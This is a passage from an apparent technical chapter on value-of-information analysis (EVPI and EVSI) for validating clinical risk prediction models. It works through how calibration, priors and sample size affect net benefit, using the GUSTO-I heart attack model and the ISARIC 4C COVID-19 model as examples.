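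The proof is short. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose true risk is at most x, let p be the prevalence and let c be the c-statistic. Then, integrating from 0 to 1,

∫ F(x) dx = 1 − p

∫ F(x)² dx = 1 − 2cp + (2c − 1)p².

The prevalence therefore determines the area under F, and the c-statistic then determines the area under F². Two different curves with the same area must cross, and in the families that the proof covers they cross only once. The curve that is lower before the crossing and higher after it has the larger area under F², because squaring has more effect where F is larger. The two distributions therefore cannot have the same c-statistic.

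The method depends on these conditions:

- The true risk always rises with the predicted risk. For a straight calibration line, this means a positive slope. The c-statistic of the predictions is then also the c-statistic of the true risks.
- Any two quantiles are enough to identify a distribution within the family. This is what prevents a second crossing, and it holds for the beta, logit-normal and probit-normal families.
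- F rises continuously, without jumps. A bedside score with only five or six possible values does not meet this condition, so for such a score the method is at best an approximation.

In the researchers' example, the prevalence is 0.25, the c-statistic is 0.75, the slope is 1.1 and the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.9. If the true risks are logit-normal, the prevalence and c-statistic imply that their log-odds have a mean of −1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.04. The ratio implies an average predicted risk of 0.25/0.9, or 27.8%, so the model overestimates risk on average. With a slope of 1.1, the intercept must be −0.089 to produce that average. The four statistics therefore determine both the distribution of true risks and the calibration line.

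In tests, the software recovered the prevalence and c-statistic to within 0.005 for typical values, though it may not work well when the c-statistic is below 0.51 or above 0.99. Even when it recovers both accurately, the resulting distribution of risks can be wrong if the analyst has chosen the wrong family of distributions. If the published paper has a histogram of predicted risks, the analyst can check which family reproduces it best. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with another family to see whether the answer changes.

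So far, the example treats each summary as exact. To build a prior, the analyst gives each one a distribution based on its published estimate and confidence interval. For example, a slope of 1.1 with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.3 becomes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The computer then draws many sets of values, each with a prevalence, a c-statistic, a slope and a ratio, and applies the steps above to each set.

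Papers rarely report how errors in these estimates are related. The analyst can assume the errors are independent, or simulate many studies of the original size and use the correlations among the simulated estimates.

### How miscalibration moves the treatment rule

Doctors apply the threshold to predicted risks, but the benefit or harm to patients depends on their true risks. The calibration line gives the true risk, h(z), of a patient whose predicted risk is exactly at the threshold z. With a threshold of 20%, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, the predicted log-odds of −1.386 correspond to true log-odds of −1.886, so h(z) is about 13%.

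Doctors who intend to treat patients with a risk of at least 20% would therefore be treating everyone whose true risk is at least 13%. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 13%, they would treat 13 correctly and 87 unnecessarily. A 20% threshold implies that four unnecessary treatments cancel out the benefit of one correct treatment, so the 87 cancel out the benefit of about 22, for a net loss equivalent to about 9 correct treatments.

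Sensitivity and specificity follow from h(z). If f(r) is the density of true risks, then

Se = (1/p) × ∫ r f(r) dr, from h(z) to 1

Sp = (1/(1 − p)) × ∫ (1 − r) f(r) dr, from 0 to h(z).

The first integral adds up the expected outcomes among treated patients, and the second adds up the untreated patients without the outcome. Both results go directly into the net benefit formula.

In the example with a prevalence of 0.25, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 16.6%. About 61% of patients are above the 20% threshold, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 47%. The model's net benefit is 0.113, compared with 0.0625 for treating everyone. A perfectly calibrated model with the same c-statistic would reach 0.115, so the miscalibration lowers net benefit by about 2 true positives per 1,000 patients. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, the reduction would be about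 8 per 1,000.

### Why calibration has such a strong effect on the value of more data

Neither of these errors would make the model worse than treating everyone, but in other circumstances an error of the same size can remove the whole benefit. The 2023 simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues started from a correct model with a c-statistic of 0.70 and an outcome prevalence of 20%. Shifting the model's intercept changed the value of perfect information sharply, in a strongly non-linear pattern that differed between thresholds. Improving the model's discrimination, as measured by the c-statistic, generally lowered the value.

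The formulas above help explain both results. The table applies them to a population like the simulated one, with a 10% threshold and a slope of 1, and adds a second model with a c-statistic of about 0.8. It shows how many true positives each model gains per 1,000 patients, compared with treating everyone.

| Calibration intercept | True risk when the prediction is 10% | Gain with a c-statistic of 0.70 | Gain with a c-statistic of about 0.8 |
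|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (overestimates risk) | 4% | 1 | 14 |
| −0.5 | 6% | 4 | 20 |
| 0 (calibrated) | 10% | 7 | 23 |
| +0.5 | 15% | 0 | 19 |
| +1 (underestimates risk) | 23% | −26 | 5 |

Even when the weaker model is calibrated, its margin over treating everyone is only 7 per 1,000. If it overestimates risk, the margin shrinks towards zero, because nearly everyone is above the threshold and so almost everyone is treated. Underestimation is much more harmful. According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), a model is better than treating everyone if the share with the outcome among the patients it leaves untreated is below the threshold. The calibrated model leaves 20% of patients untreated, and 7% of them have the outcome. At an intercept of +0.5, it leaves 42% untreated and 10% of them have the outcome, so it is no better than treating everyone.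 At +1, the figures are 68% and 13%.

More data are most valuable when the strategies perform similarly and the evidence leaves real doubt about which is better. At an intercept of +0.5, the weaker model and treating everyone are tied, so even a small uncertainty about performance can lead the panel to choose wrongly. At +1, the model is so much worse than treating everyone that a further study would be unlikely to change the decision. At −1, a wrong choice would do little harm. The value of information can therefore rise and then fall as calibration gets worse.

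The stronger model has a wider margin throughout, so plausible errors in its calibration are less likely to change the decision. A high c-statistic does not make validation unnecessary, though, because a large enough underestimate of risk would make even this model worse than treating everyone.

At thresholds above the prevalence, the harmful error is overestimation, as with the cardiovascular models. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, where they simulated many combinations of prevalence, discrimination and miscalibration. They also varied the calibration slope. A slope below 1 could do harm at thresholds above and below the prevalence, while a slope above 1 reduced net benefit but never below that of a default strategy. The most important part of the prior for the slope is therefore the probability that it is well below 1.

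Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example, a model built on 150 Norwegian patients to predict which men would have only benign tissue left in their lymph nodes after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. In 315 patients from Indiana, the c-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but the calibration slope was 0.53. The model did worse than a default strategy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%, and recalibration removed the harm.

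### Average performance and performance in a new place

Calibration also tends to be less predictable than discrimination when a model is used in a new place. One example is the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether a patient in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, meaning that they die or need critical care or help with breathing. The developers used records from nine UK health regions. They set London aside, then tested the model on each of the other eight regions in turn, after fitting it to the remaining seven. These eight regions supplied 70,349 patients, about 43% of whom deteriorated.

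The developers combined the eight sets of results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that true performance varies between regions. Their published confidence intervals describe the average across regions. To plan an imaginary validation study in London, Sadatsafavi and colleagues needed to know how the model might perform in one more region. They repeated the meta-analysis and calculated prediction intervals, which include the variation between regions as well as the uncertainty about the average.

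| Measure | Average across regions (95% interval) | A new region (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.746 to 0.775 |
| Calibration slope | 0.97 to 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.04 |
| Mean calibration | −0.12 to 0.09 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The interval for the c-statistic barely widens, but the interval for mean calibration more than doubles in width. If London's panel had used the published interval, it would have been far too confident about mean calibration, which can reduce net benefit the most when it is poor. Adding more patients from the same eight regions would not remove most of the extra width, because it comes from real differences between regions.

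The scale of the mean calibration figures also needs checking. Sadatsafavi and colleagues define mean calibration as the difference between average observed risk and average predicted risk. On that scale, the model could be wrong by 25 percentage points in a new region, which seems implausibly large when the prediction interval for prevalence runs only from 37% to 49%. Validation papers often report a similar measure in log-odds, where 0.25 would be about 6 percentage points at this prevalence. An analyst who confuses the two scales will make this part of the prior about four times too wide or too narrow.

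A hospital that contributed to a meta-analysis is in a better position than London's panel, because its prior can combine its own results with those of the other centres. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models in Multicenter Studies*, Wynants, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined results for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, from 36 centres. For a centre outside the meta-analysis, the analyst has only the prediction for a new centre, which gave a 3% probability that a default strategy would be better than ADNEX.

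### Discounting evidence from elsewhere

Using a prediction interval for London assumes that the regions are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests the model will perform better or worse in London than in the others. This was a reasonable starting point for regions with one health service and one disease, but it is harder to defend for a model from another country or decade. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that no model is ever truly validated, because performance varies with place and time.

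If the analyst knows how the target population differs, the prior can include the difference. For example, if the outcome is less common locally, the analyst can shift the distribution of true risks to match the local prevalence, using a range if that prevalence is uncertain. If the evidence comes from the model's own development study, the calibration slope is probably too favourable, because models tend to fit their development data too closely. The analyst can then subtract a penalty from the slope. The penalty should also have a range, because its correct size is uncertain.

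If the analyst suspects a difference but doesn't know its direction, the simplest remedy is to give outside patients less weight. Suppose a study elsewhere found that a model flagged 320 of 400 patients with the outcome. At full weight, this gives a 95% range for sensitivity of about 76% to 84%. If each outside patient counts as a fifth of a local one, the range widens to about 71% to 88%. The estimate stays at 80%, so discounting allows for unknown differences but does not correct for results that are too good.

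The analyst still has to justify the size of the discount, and past validations of other models can help. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* describes an analysis of how much the c-statistic varies between settings, based on 469 models with at least one external validation each. A panel with only one external result could use such variation to widen its prior for discrimination, but it would need separate evidence for calibration.

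### The objection that priors are subjective

These adjustments involve judgement, so two analysts who read the same papers can produce different priors, and the difference may affect the decision. In the two-value example, changing the odds of the lower sensitivity cut the value of perfect information by four-fifths.

In their paper on sample size, Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept that ISARIC 4C was a convenient case, and that a prior based on a single development study would be more subjective. However, the conventional method for choosing a sample size also requires assumptions about the c-statistic and the calibration slope, and it treats the assumed values as certain. Researchers then usually ignore the earlier evidence once the new data arrive. In the ISARIC example, this would discard information about prevalence equivalent to a sample of 281 patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest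 that objectivity could instead mean stating the prior evidence openly, along with every adjustment for differences between populations.

Stating a prior openly lets others check it, but someone with an interest in the result can still choose a convenient one. If a company claims to be nearly certain that its model performs well, its calculation will show that further validation is worth almost nothing. A panel can guard against this by repeating the calculation with a more sceptical prior, such as one with a lower slope and a wider range for the intercept. If a study looks worthwhile under only one of the priors, the panel should find out which assumption causes the difference before relying on either result.

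## Calculating the most that further validation could be worth

Once a panel has a prior for its model's performance, it can calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average gain from learning the true performance before deciding whether to use the model. No validation study can have an expected worth greater than the EVPI, so if the EVPI is too small to matter, the panel can rule out a study of any size.

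Sadatsafavi and colleagues defined EVPI for validation studies in their 2023 paper. The definition compares two panels. One has to choose now, so it picks the strategy with the highest expected net benefit. The other learns the true net benefits first and then picks whichever strategy is best. EVPI is the difference between what the two can expect:

EVPI = E[max{0, NB(model), NB(all)}] − max{0, E[NB(model)], E[NB(all)]}

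Here E means the average over the prior, NB(all) is the net benefit of treating everyone, and 0 is the net benefit of treating no one.

In the earlier two-value example, a panel that knew the truth would average a net benefit of 117.5 per 1,000 patients, and one that had to choose now would expect 106.5. The difference is the 11 per 1,000 found before.

EVPI is never negative, because a panel that knows the truth can still make the choice it would have made otherwise. It is zero when the same strategy is best for every set of values the prior allows.

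### A model tested on 500 heart attack patients

The standard worked example uses the heart attack model and the pilot sample of 500 US patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted the model to 17,796 non-US patients in GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs, and drew the 500 at random from the trial's US patients. The imagined US panel is deciding whether doctors should use the model to choose patients for more aggressive treatment.

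At the 2% threshold, where the harm of 49 unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one correct treatment, the model flagged 41 of the 43 patients who died and 310 of the 457 survivors.

At this threshold, treating everyone is much better than treating no one, so the model is useful only if it does better than treating everyone. The model spares 147 survivors an unnecessary treatment, which is worth 147/49 = 3 true positives, but it misses 2 patients who died. The net gain is 1 true positive in 500 patients, an incremental net benefit of 0.0020.

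The full calculation gives the same answer. The model's net benefit is (41 − 310/49)/500, or 0.0693, and that of treating everyone is (43 − 457/49)/500, or 0.0673. On this evidence the panel should use the model, although its advantage is only 2 true positives per 1,000 patients, despite a c-statistic of 0.85.

### The bootstrap, row by row

The panel's next question is how often, and by how much, that choice would turn out to be wrong. If it has the individual patients' data, it can find out with a bootstrap:

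1. Give each of the 500 patients a random weight, as in the Bayesian bootstrap described earlier, but scaled to an average of 1. In the ordinary bootstrap, the weight is the number of times the patient comes up when the computer draws 500 patients with replacement.
2. Calculate the net benefit of each strategy in the weighted sample, and treat the results as the true values.
3. Record the highest of the three.
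4. Repeat many times and average each column.

The table shows four of the 10,000 repetitions in the 2023 paper and the averages across all 10,000. It omits treating no one because its net benefit is 0 in every row.

| Repetition | Use the model | Treat everyone | Best strategy | Net benefit of the best | Gain over using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | Use the model | 0.0830 | 0 |
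| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | Treat everyone | 0.1010 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | Use the model | 0.0787 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0704 | 0.0654 | Use the model | 0.0704 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | | 0.0699 | 0.0005 |

In the first row, knowing the truth would not help, because the panel is already using the model, which is the best strategy. In the second row, the panel would have switched to treating everyone and gained 0.0074. Over all the rows, a panel that knew the truth would average 0.0699, while one that always used the model would average 0.0694, so the EVPI is 0.0005.

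The model was the best strategy in 75.9% of the same rows, which is its estimated probability of being best. Treating everyone was best in 24.1%, and treating no one was never best. The 95% interval for the model's incremental net benefit over treating everyone ran from −0.0050 to +0.0055. Because this interval includes zero, a conventional significance test would not show that the model is better, though statisticians disagree about whether that should matter to the panel.

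The probability that the model is best doesn't measure how much patients lose if it isn't. A 24% chance of being wrong is trivial if the wrong choice loses 1 true positive in 100,000 patients, but serious if it loses 1 in 50. EVPI multiplies the chance of being wrong by the average loss when wrong. In the heart attack example, the loss averages about 2 true positives per 1,000 patients in the rows where the model is the wrong choice, and multiplying this by 24% gives the EVPI of 0.5 per 1,000. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) offers a partial remedy for panels that prefer probabilities, which is to calculate the chance that one strategy beats another by at least a margin the panel cares about.

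In *Package 'predtools'*, Sadatsafavi, Adibi and colleagues provide a function for this calculation, so panels don't have to program it themselves. The function runs in R, a free statistical language, and requires only the patients' outcomes, their predicted risks and the thresholds of interest. It runs 1,000 repetitions by default, which is rather few for the heart attack example because the EVPI would typically be off by about 10% through chance alone. With 10,000 repetitions, the error would be about 3%.

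### The normal approximation

An analyst can also check the EVPI by hand if the estimated incremental net benefit is roughly normally distributed. This requires the estimate's standard error, which is calculated from each patient's contribution to the model's incremental net benefit. Patients above the threshold contribute 0 because they receive treatment under both strategies. Below the threshold, each survivor contributes 1/49 and each patient who died contributes −1. Across the 500 patients, these values have a mean of 0.0020 and a standard deviation of 0.064, so the standard error is 0.064/√500, or about 0.0029.

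The rest is the "unit normal loss" formula, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work on decisions. If m is the size of the difference between the two leading strategies, s is its standard error and k = m/s, then

EVPI = s × φ(k) − m × Φ(−k),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The term Φ(−k) is the probability that the strategy which looks best is really the worse one.

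In the example, k is 0.0020/0.00287, or 0.70. The height of the curve there is 0.313, and the area beyond it is 0.243. The EVPI is

0.00287 × 0.313 − 0.0020 × 0.243 = 0.0004.

This agrees with the normal-distribution method in the 2023 paper, which also gave 0.0004, and the implied probability that the model is best, about 76%, matches the bootstrap. The bootstrap's EVPI is slightly higher because the possible errors are lopsided. The true number of deaths the model misses may be far above 2 in 500 patients but can't be below zero, so a symmetrical curve understates the chance of many missed deaths.

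The hand calculation compares only two strategies. That is safe here, because the net benefit of treating everyone is more than five standard errors above zero, so treating no one has practically no chance of being best. When all three strategies are in contention, the analyst needs the standard errors of both net benefits and the correlation between them. Write TP and FP for the proportions of all patients who are true and false positives under the model, p for the prevalence, n for the sample size and w for z/(1 − z). Then

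var[NB(model)] = [TP(1 − TP) + w² × FP(1 − FP) + 2w × TP × FP] / n

var[NB(all)] = p(1 − p) / [n(1 − z)²]

cov = [(1 − p) × TP + w × p × FP] / [n(1 − z)].

(The 2023 paper prints the second formula with n² where n should be, which would make that standard error 22 times too small in this example.)

For the heart attack patients, the standard error of the net benefit is 0.0124 for the model and 0.0128 for treating everyone, each over four times the standard error of the difference. The two net benefits have a correlation of 0.97 because both rise and fall with the number of deaths in the sample. A decision curve with a separate confidence band around each line therefore makes the choice look much more uncertain than it is. The bands overlap almost completely, but most of their width comes from uncertainty about the death rate, which affects both strategies in the same direction.

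Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, derived a formula for calculating the EVPI for three strategies from these quantities. They checked it against simulation for 252 combinations of means, variances and correlations, then applied it to a trial of three inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease. The formula gave an EVPI of $1,019 per patient, and the bootstrap gave $976, with a simulation error of about $61. The formula takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. They believe, however, that no such formula exists for more than three strategies, so a panel comparing two models with both defaults would have to simulate.

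### Two missed deaths

The agreement between the methods suggests the arithmetic is right, but they all use the same 500 patients, and at a 2% threshold very few of those patients affect the answer. The 351 patients above the threshold make no difference to the comparison between using the model and treating everyone. Sparing the 147 survivors below the threshold from treatment adds as much net benefit as 3 true positives, give or take about 0.2. The two deaths that the model missed account for 97% of the variance in the incremental net benefit.

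In the bootstrap, treating everyone comes out best when the combined weight of those two patients is more than about 3. In the second row of the table above, their combined weight must have been nearly 7.

Suppose the sample of 500 had happened to include a different number of missed deaths, with 43 deaths and 147 spared survivors as before. The Bayesian bootstrap would then give these results:

| Deaths the model missed | Incremental net benefit | Best strategy on this evidence | EVPI |
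|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0060 | Use the model | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0040 | Use the model | 0.0001 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.0020 | Use the model | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0 | Tie | 0.0014 |
| 4 | −0.0020 | Treat everyone | 0.0007 |

One more missed death would nearly triple the EVPI and remove any reason to prefer the model, while one fewer would cut the EVPI by about four-fifths. If the model really misses 2 deaths in every 500 patients, a sample would often have 1 or 3 missed deaths by chance.

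The choice of prior has a similar effect. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2025) analysed the same counts with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior instead of the bootstrap, and the EVPI rose from 0.0005 to 0.00125. The flat prior for sensitivity in effect adds two imaginary patients who died, one flagged by the model and one missed. The missed death has much more influence because the data contain only 2 missed deaths, compared with 41 flagged ones. The expected number of missed deaths per 500 patients rises from 2 to about 2.9, while the spared survivors are still worth 3.0. The incremental net benefit therefore falls from 0.0020 to about 0.00016, almost a tie, and the probability that the model is best falls to about 60%.

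| | Bootstrap (2023 paper) | Flat prior (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental net benefit | 0.0020 | 0.00016 |
| Probability that the model is best | 76% | about 60% |
| EVPI | 0.0005 | 0.00125 |

The flat prior is hard to defend as a description of what anyone believes about this model. It puts the average sensitivity at 50% before seeing the data, yet the model flags 70% of all patients at this threshold, so even flagging patients at random would catch about 70% of deaths. The bootstrap errs in the other direction, because it assumes that the 500 patients are the panel's only evidence. The model's developers had data on more than 1,200 deaths outside the United States, and the share of those that the model flagged is good evidence about its sensitivity. A prior based on that share, discounted for the difference in country and for testing the model on its own development data, would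 be better than either.

Both calculations support using the model now and show some value in further data, but they differ in how much. A panel should report the EVPI under each prior it considers reasonable. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes this systematic by searching over a set of acceptable priors and reporting the range of values, instead of relying on one prior. For the heart attack model, just two priors give a range from 0.0005 to 0.00125.

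### When the answer is zero

The first row of the table of missed deaths shows a worse problem. If the model had missed no deaths, the bootstrap would have put the EVPI at exactly zero and the probability that the model is best at 100%. The panel would conclude that more data had no value, even though its existing data contained almost no information about the error that mattered most.

This happened with the real sample at a 1% threshold, where none of the roughly 65 patients below the threshold died. At this threshold, the harm of 99 unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one correct treatment, so sparing those 65 patients is worth about 0.66 of a true positive. A single death among them would have outweighed that benefit and reversed the recommendation.

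No deaths among 65 patients is weak evidence that their risk is below 1%. If the risk were exactly 1%, slightly more than half of samples this size would contain no deaths. At 2%, where treating everyone is clearly better, more than a quarter still would. The bootstrap does not account for either possibility.

With the flat prior, the 2025 paper found an EVPI of 0.00037 at this threshold. The prior adds an imaginary missed death, which brings the expected number of missed deaths per 500 patients to nearly 1, compared with a benefit of 0.66. This changes the recommendation from using the model, which the other method recommends with complete certainty, to treating everyone, by a narrow margin. The flat-prior analysis also finds value in more data, which better reflects how little 65 patients can show, but its recommendation comes from the prior, not the observed data.

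False zeros also caused the average EVPI at this threshold to rise with sample size at first. Many of the smallest samples had no deaths below the threshold, and their zeros pulled the average down. With the Bayesian bootstrap, the average was still rising between 500 and 1,000 patients. In a preprint of the 2023 paper, the researchers warn that a few observations have too much influence in such cases. They suggest a model that smooths the data or includes prior beliefs, and advise asking whether the sample is suitable for validation at all.

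An EVPI of zero can be correct. In the 2025 paper, the EVPI was also zero at thresholds of 5% and 10%, even with the flat prior and a million simulated draws. These thresholds are close to the average risk of death, where neither default strategy does well. A model that ranks patients this accurately outperforms both by so much that no plausible error in its estimated sensitivity or specificity would make it the wrong choice.

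A panel can tell the two kinds of zero EVPI apart by counting the patients who could have shown that the model was wrong. At a threshold below the prevalence, these are the patients who had the outcome but whose predicted risk was below the threshold. At a high threshold, where the model is compared with treating no one, they are mainly the patients above the threshold who did not have the outcome. If there are few or none, the panel should repeat the calculation with an explicit prior before trusting a low EVPI.

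### Reading the result

EVPI is in the same units as net benefit, so a panel can express it in true or false positives. An EVPI of 0.0005 means that, per 1,000 decisions, knowing the truth would gain an average of 0.5 true positives or, equivalently, avoid 24.5 unnecessary treatments. Whether the total gain is large depends on the number of decisions.

A national guideline could affect many patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues assumed 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States. The American Heart Association's *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics Update Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a similar total, with 605,000 first attacks and 200,000 recurrent ones, though these estimates use data from 2005 to 2014. Multiplying the EVPI by 800,000 gives a gain equivalent to finding 400 more true positives a year or avoiding 19,600 unnecessary treatments. With the flat prior, the figures are 1,004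 and 49,188. The researchers thought even the lower estimate justified collecting more data.

For a single hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year, the same EVPI of 0.0005 is equivalent to gaining one true positive every five years, or avoiding about ten unnecessary treatments a year. That hospital has little reason to run a study for its own benefit, even if a national panel has a strong reason to run one.

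A true positive in these figures is a patient who would die within 30 days and whom doctors select for more aggressive treatment, which may or may not prevent the death. Scaling up to the whole country assumes that every heart attack patient is a candidate for the treatment and resembles the people in the trial. Some patients will not be candidates, so 400 a year is only a rough indication of scale.

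A panel can also compare the EVPI with what the model already contributes. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) proposed a relative EVPI, which is the expected gain over the better default strategy with perfect information, divided by the expected gain with current information. In the heart attack example, the model's expected gain over treating everyone is 0.0020, and perfect information would raise the expected gain to 0.0025. The ratio is 1.25, which they report as a relative EVPI of 25%.

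The relative EVPI is convenient when a reader cannot judge whether an EVPI of 0.0005 is large, but it is even less stable than the EVPI itself. With the flat prior, the model is worth only 0.00016 more than treating everyone, so the relative EVPI is nearly 800%. The flat prior raises the EVPI by a factor of two and a half, and the rest of the increase in the relative EVPI comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If a default strategy is the best choice on current evidence, the ratio is infinite, or undefined if in that case perfect information would also add nothing. The number of patients affected is more useful to a panel deciding about a study.

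The 2022 paper calculated a different EVPI, for model development, which measures how much patients lose because the developers' formula is not the correct one. With 1,000 patients from GUSTO-I as the development sample, that loss was 0.0005 at a 2% threshold, and the relative EVPI was 87%. These figures resemble the validation result only by coincidence. A validation EVPI takes the formula as fixed and measures only the loss from uncertainty about whether to use it, so it can be zero for a mediocre model that is clearly better than the default strategies.

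The EVPI also describes a single population. Wynants and colleagues found for the ovarian tumour model that the EVPI can be zero for one decision covering all hospitals while individual hospitals would still gain from knowing their own results.

### How the value falls as evidence accumulates

The more validation data researchers already have, the less they normally have left to learn. In the 2023 simulations of a correct model, the average EVPI fell with each doubling of the sample between 250 and 2,000 patients. Each doubling reduced the EVPI by less than the one before because less of it remained. The bootstrap and normal methods gave nearly identical results throughout.

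They then returned to the heart attack data and drew repeated samples of increasing size, up to all 23,034 US patients. As the samples grew, the EVPI fell steeply at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and more slowly at 2%. With the full sample, it was zero at all three thresholds and 0.000005 at 1%, which is about 4 true positives a year for 800,000 heart attacks. A panel with the full sample could stop collecting more data for any of these thresholds.

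The unit normal loss formula shows why the fall can be so rapid. Suppose the proportions in the sample of 500 held exactly in samples of other sizes, so that the incremental net benefit at the 2% threshold stayed at 0.0020:

| Patients in the validation sample | Standard error | EVPI | True positives per 800,000 heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | 650 |
| 500 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 330 |
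| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 140 |
| 2,000 | 0.0014 | 0.00005 | 43 |
| 4,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 7 |

Increasing the sample from 250 patients to 4,000 cuts the standard error by 75% and the EVPI by almost 99%. With 250 patients, the margin is half a standard error, so the model could easily be the wrong choice. With 4,000, the margin is two standard errors, so a wrong choice is unlikely, and the loss from one would probably be small.

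In real samples, the proportions would change as patients were added. A panel that collected another 500 patients might find that the model misses more deaths than first seemed, which would bring the strategies closer to a tie and raise the EVPI. The table therefore doesn't show how much a panel would gain by going from 500 patients to 1,000. To estimate that gain, the panel needs the expected value of sample information, which averages over the results that a new study might produce.

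## Calculating what a study of a given size is worth, and choosing its size

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain in net benefit per decision from a validation study of a stated size. A panel can calculate it before recruiting a single patient, by simulating the results that the study might produce. Sadatsafavi and colleagues defined it for validation studies in 2025:

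EVSI = E_D[max{0, E[NB(model) | D], E[NB(all) | D]}] − max{0, E[NB(model)], E[NB(all)]}

D is the study's data. The inner averages are what the panel would expect from each strategy after updating its prior with those data. The outer average, E_D, is over all the data sets the study might produce, given the prior. The last term is the same as in the EVPI formula.

An analyst estimates the first term by simulating the whole process many times:

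1. Draw a prevalence, a sensitivity and a specificity from the prior, and treat them as the truth.
2. Simulate a study of N patients from a population with those values.
3. Add the simulated data to the prior, and choose the strategy with the highest expected net benefit.
4. Record the net benefit of the chosen strategy under the true values from step 1.

The EVSI is the average of the results from step 4 minus the expected net benefit of the best strategy on current evidence. Step 3 uses the study's evidence because that is all the panel will have when it chooses, while step 4 uses the truth because that determines what happens to patients. Scoring each choice by the simulated study's raw results would overestimate the study's value, because a strategy that comes out best in a sample often does so partly by chance.

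### The beta-binomial algorithm

These steps are easy to program if the prior consists of separate beta distributions for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. For the heart attack model at a 2% threshold, for example, combining a flat prior with the pilot sample of 500 patients gave Beta(44, 458) for prevalence, Beta(42, 3) for sensitivity and Beta(148, 311) for specificity.

Suppose step 1 produces a true prevalence of 8%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 32%. For a study of 1,000 patients, the computer then draws three numbers from binomial distributions: how many patients die, how many of those deaths the model flags, and how many survivors are below the threshold. One possible result is 82 deaths, of which the model flags 77, and 918 survivors, of whom 295 are below the threshold.

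In step 3, the analyst adds these counts to the prior:

- Prevalence: (44 + 82)/(502 + 1,000) = 8.4%
- Sensitivity: (42 + 77)/(45 + 82) = 93.7%
- Specificity: (148 + 295)/(459 + 918) = 32.2%

The three distributions remain independent, so these averages can go directly into the net benefit formula. The model's expected net benefit is 0.0659, compared with 0.0652 for treating everyone, so the panel chooses the model. Under the true values, however, the model's net benefit is 0.0592, which is the value recorded in step 4, and treating everyone would give 0.0612. The panel chose wrongly because the model missed 5 deaths in the study when it would usually miss about 8.

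The table shows this repetition (the second) with three other invented ones. Gains are in true positives per 1,000 patients, compared with treating everyone.

| Repetition | True gain from using the model | Deaths missed in the study | Choice after the study | Gain from that choice | Gain if the panel knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2 | Use the model | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 5 | Use the model | −2.0 | 0 |
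| 3 | −3.1 | 11 | Treat everyone | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 8 | Treat everyone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | | | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Without a study, the panel would use the model every time and gain an average of 0.2. The study raises the average to 0.6, mainly by preventing the mistake in the third repetition, although it causes a new mistake in the fourth. Knowing the truth would raise the average to 1.5.

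### What 1,000 more heart attack patients would be worth

Using a million repetitions, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that at the 2% threshold, a study of 1,000 patients had an EVSI of 0.00101, or 81% of the EVPI of 0.00125. For 800,000 heart attacks a year, that EVSI is equivalent to gaining 806 true positives or avoiding 39,500 unnecessary treatments. EVSI rose steeply with sample size for small studies and then flattened, with little to gain beyond 4,000 patients. At the 5% and 10% thresholds, the EVPI was zero, so the EVSI was also zero for a study of any size.

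The result again depends mostly on missed deaths. A sample of 1,000 would include about 88 deaths, and the model would miss about 6 of them on average. If it missed 6 or fewer, the panel would normally continue to use it, and if it missed 7 or more, the panel would switch to treating everyone. Under the prior, the chance of a switch is about 36%. A switch gains about 2.8 true positives per 1,000 patients on average, and 36% of 2.8 is about 1.0, which matches the EVSI.

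The unit normal loss formula from the EVPI calculation provides another check. Under the flat prior, the model's incremental net benefit has a mean of 0.00016 and a standard deviation of about 0.0034. A study will change the panel's estimate, but by less than learning the truth would. *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2025) treats the updated estimate as a weighted average of the prior mean and the study's result. In a study of N patients, the result gets a weight of N/(N + n), where n is the number of patients the prior is worth, here about 500. Before the study, the updated estimate therefore has a standard deviation of √(N/(N + n)) times the prior's.

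For 1,000 new patients, this is 0.0034 × √(1,000/1,500), or 0.00278. Putting it into the formula gives

0.00278 × 0.398 − 0.00016 × 0.477 = 0.00103,

which is within about 2% of the simulated value. The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the returns diminish:

| New patients | EVSI | Share of EVPI | True positives per 800,000 heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00048 | 37% | 380 |
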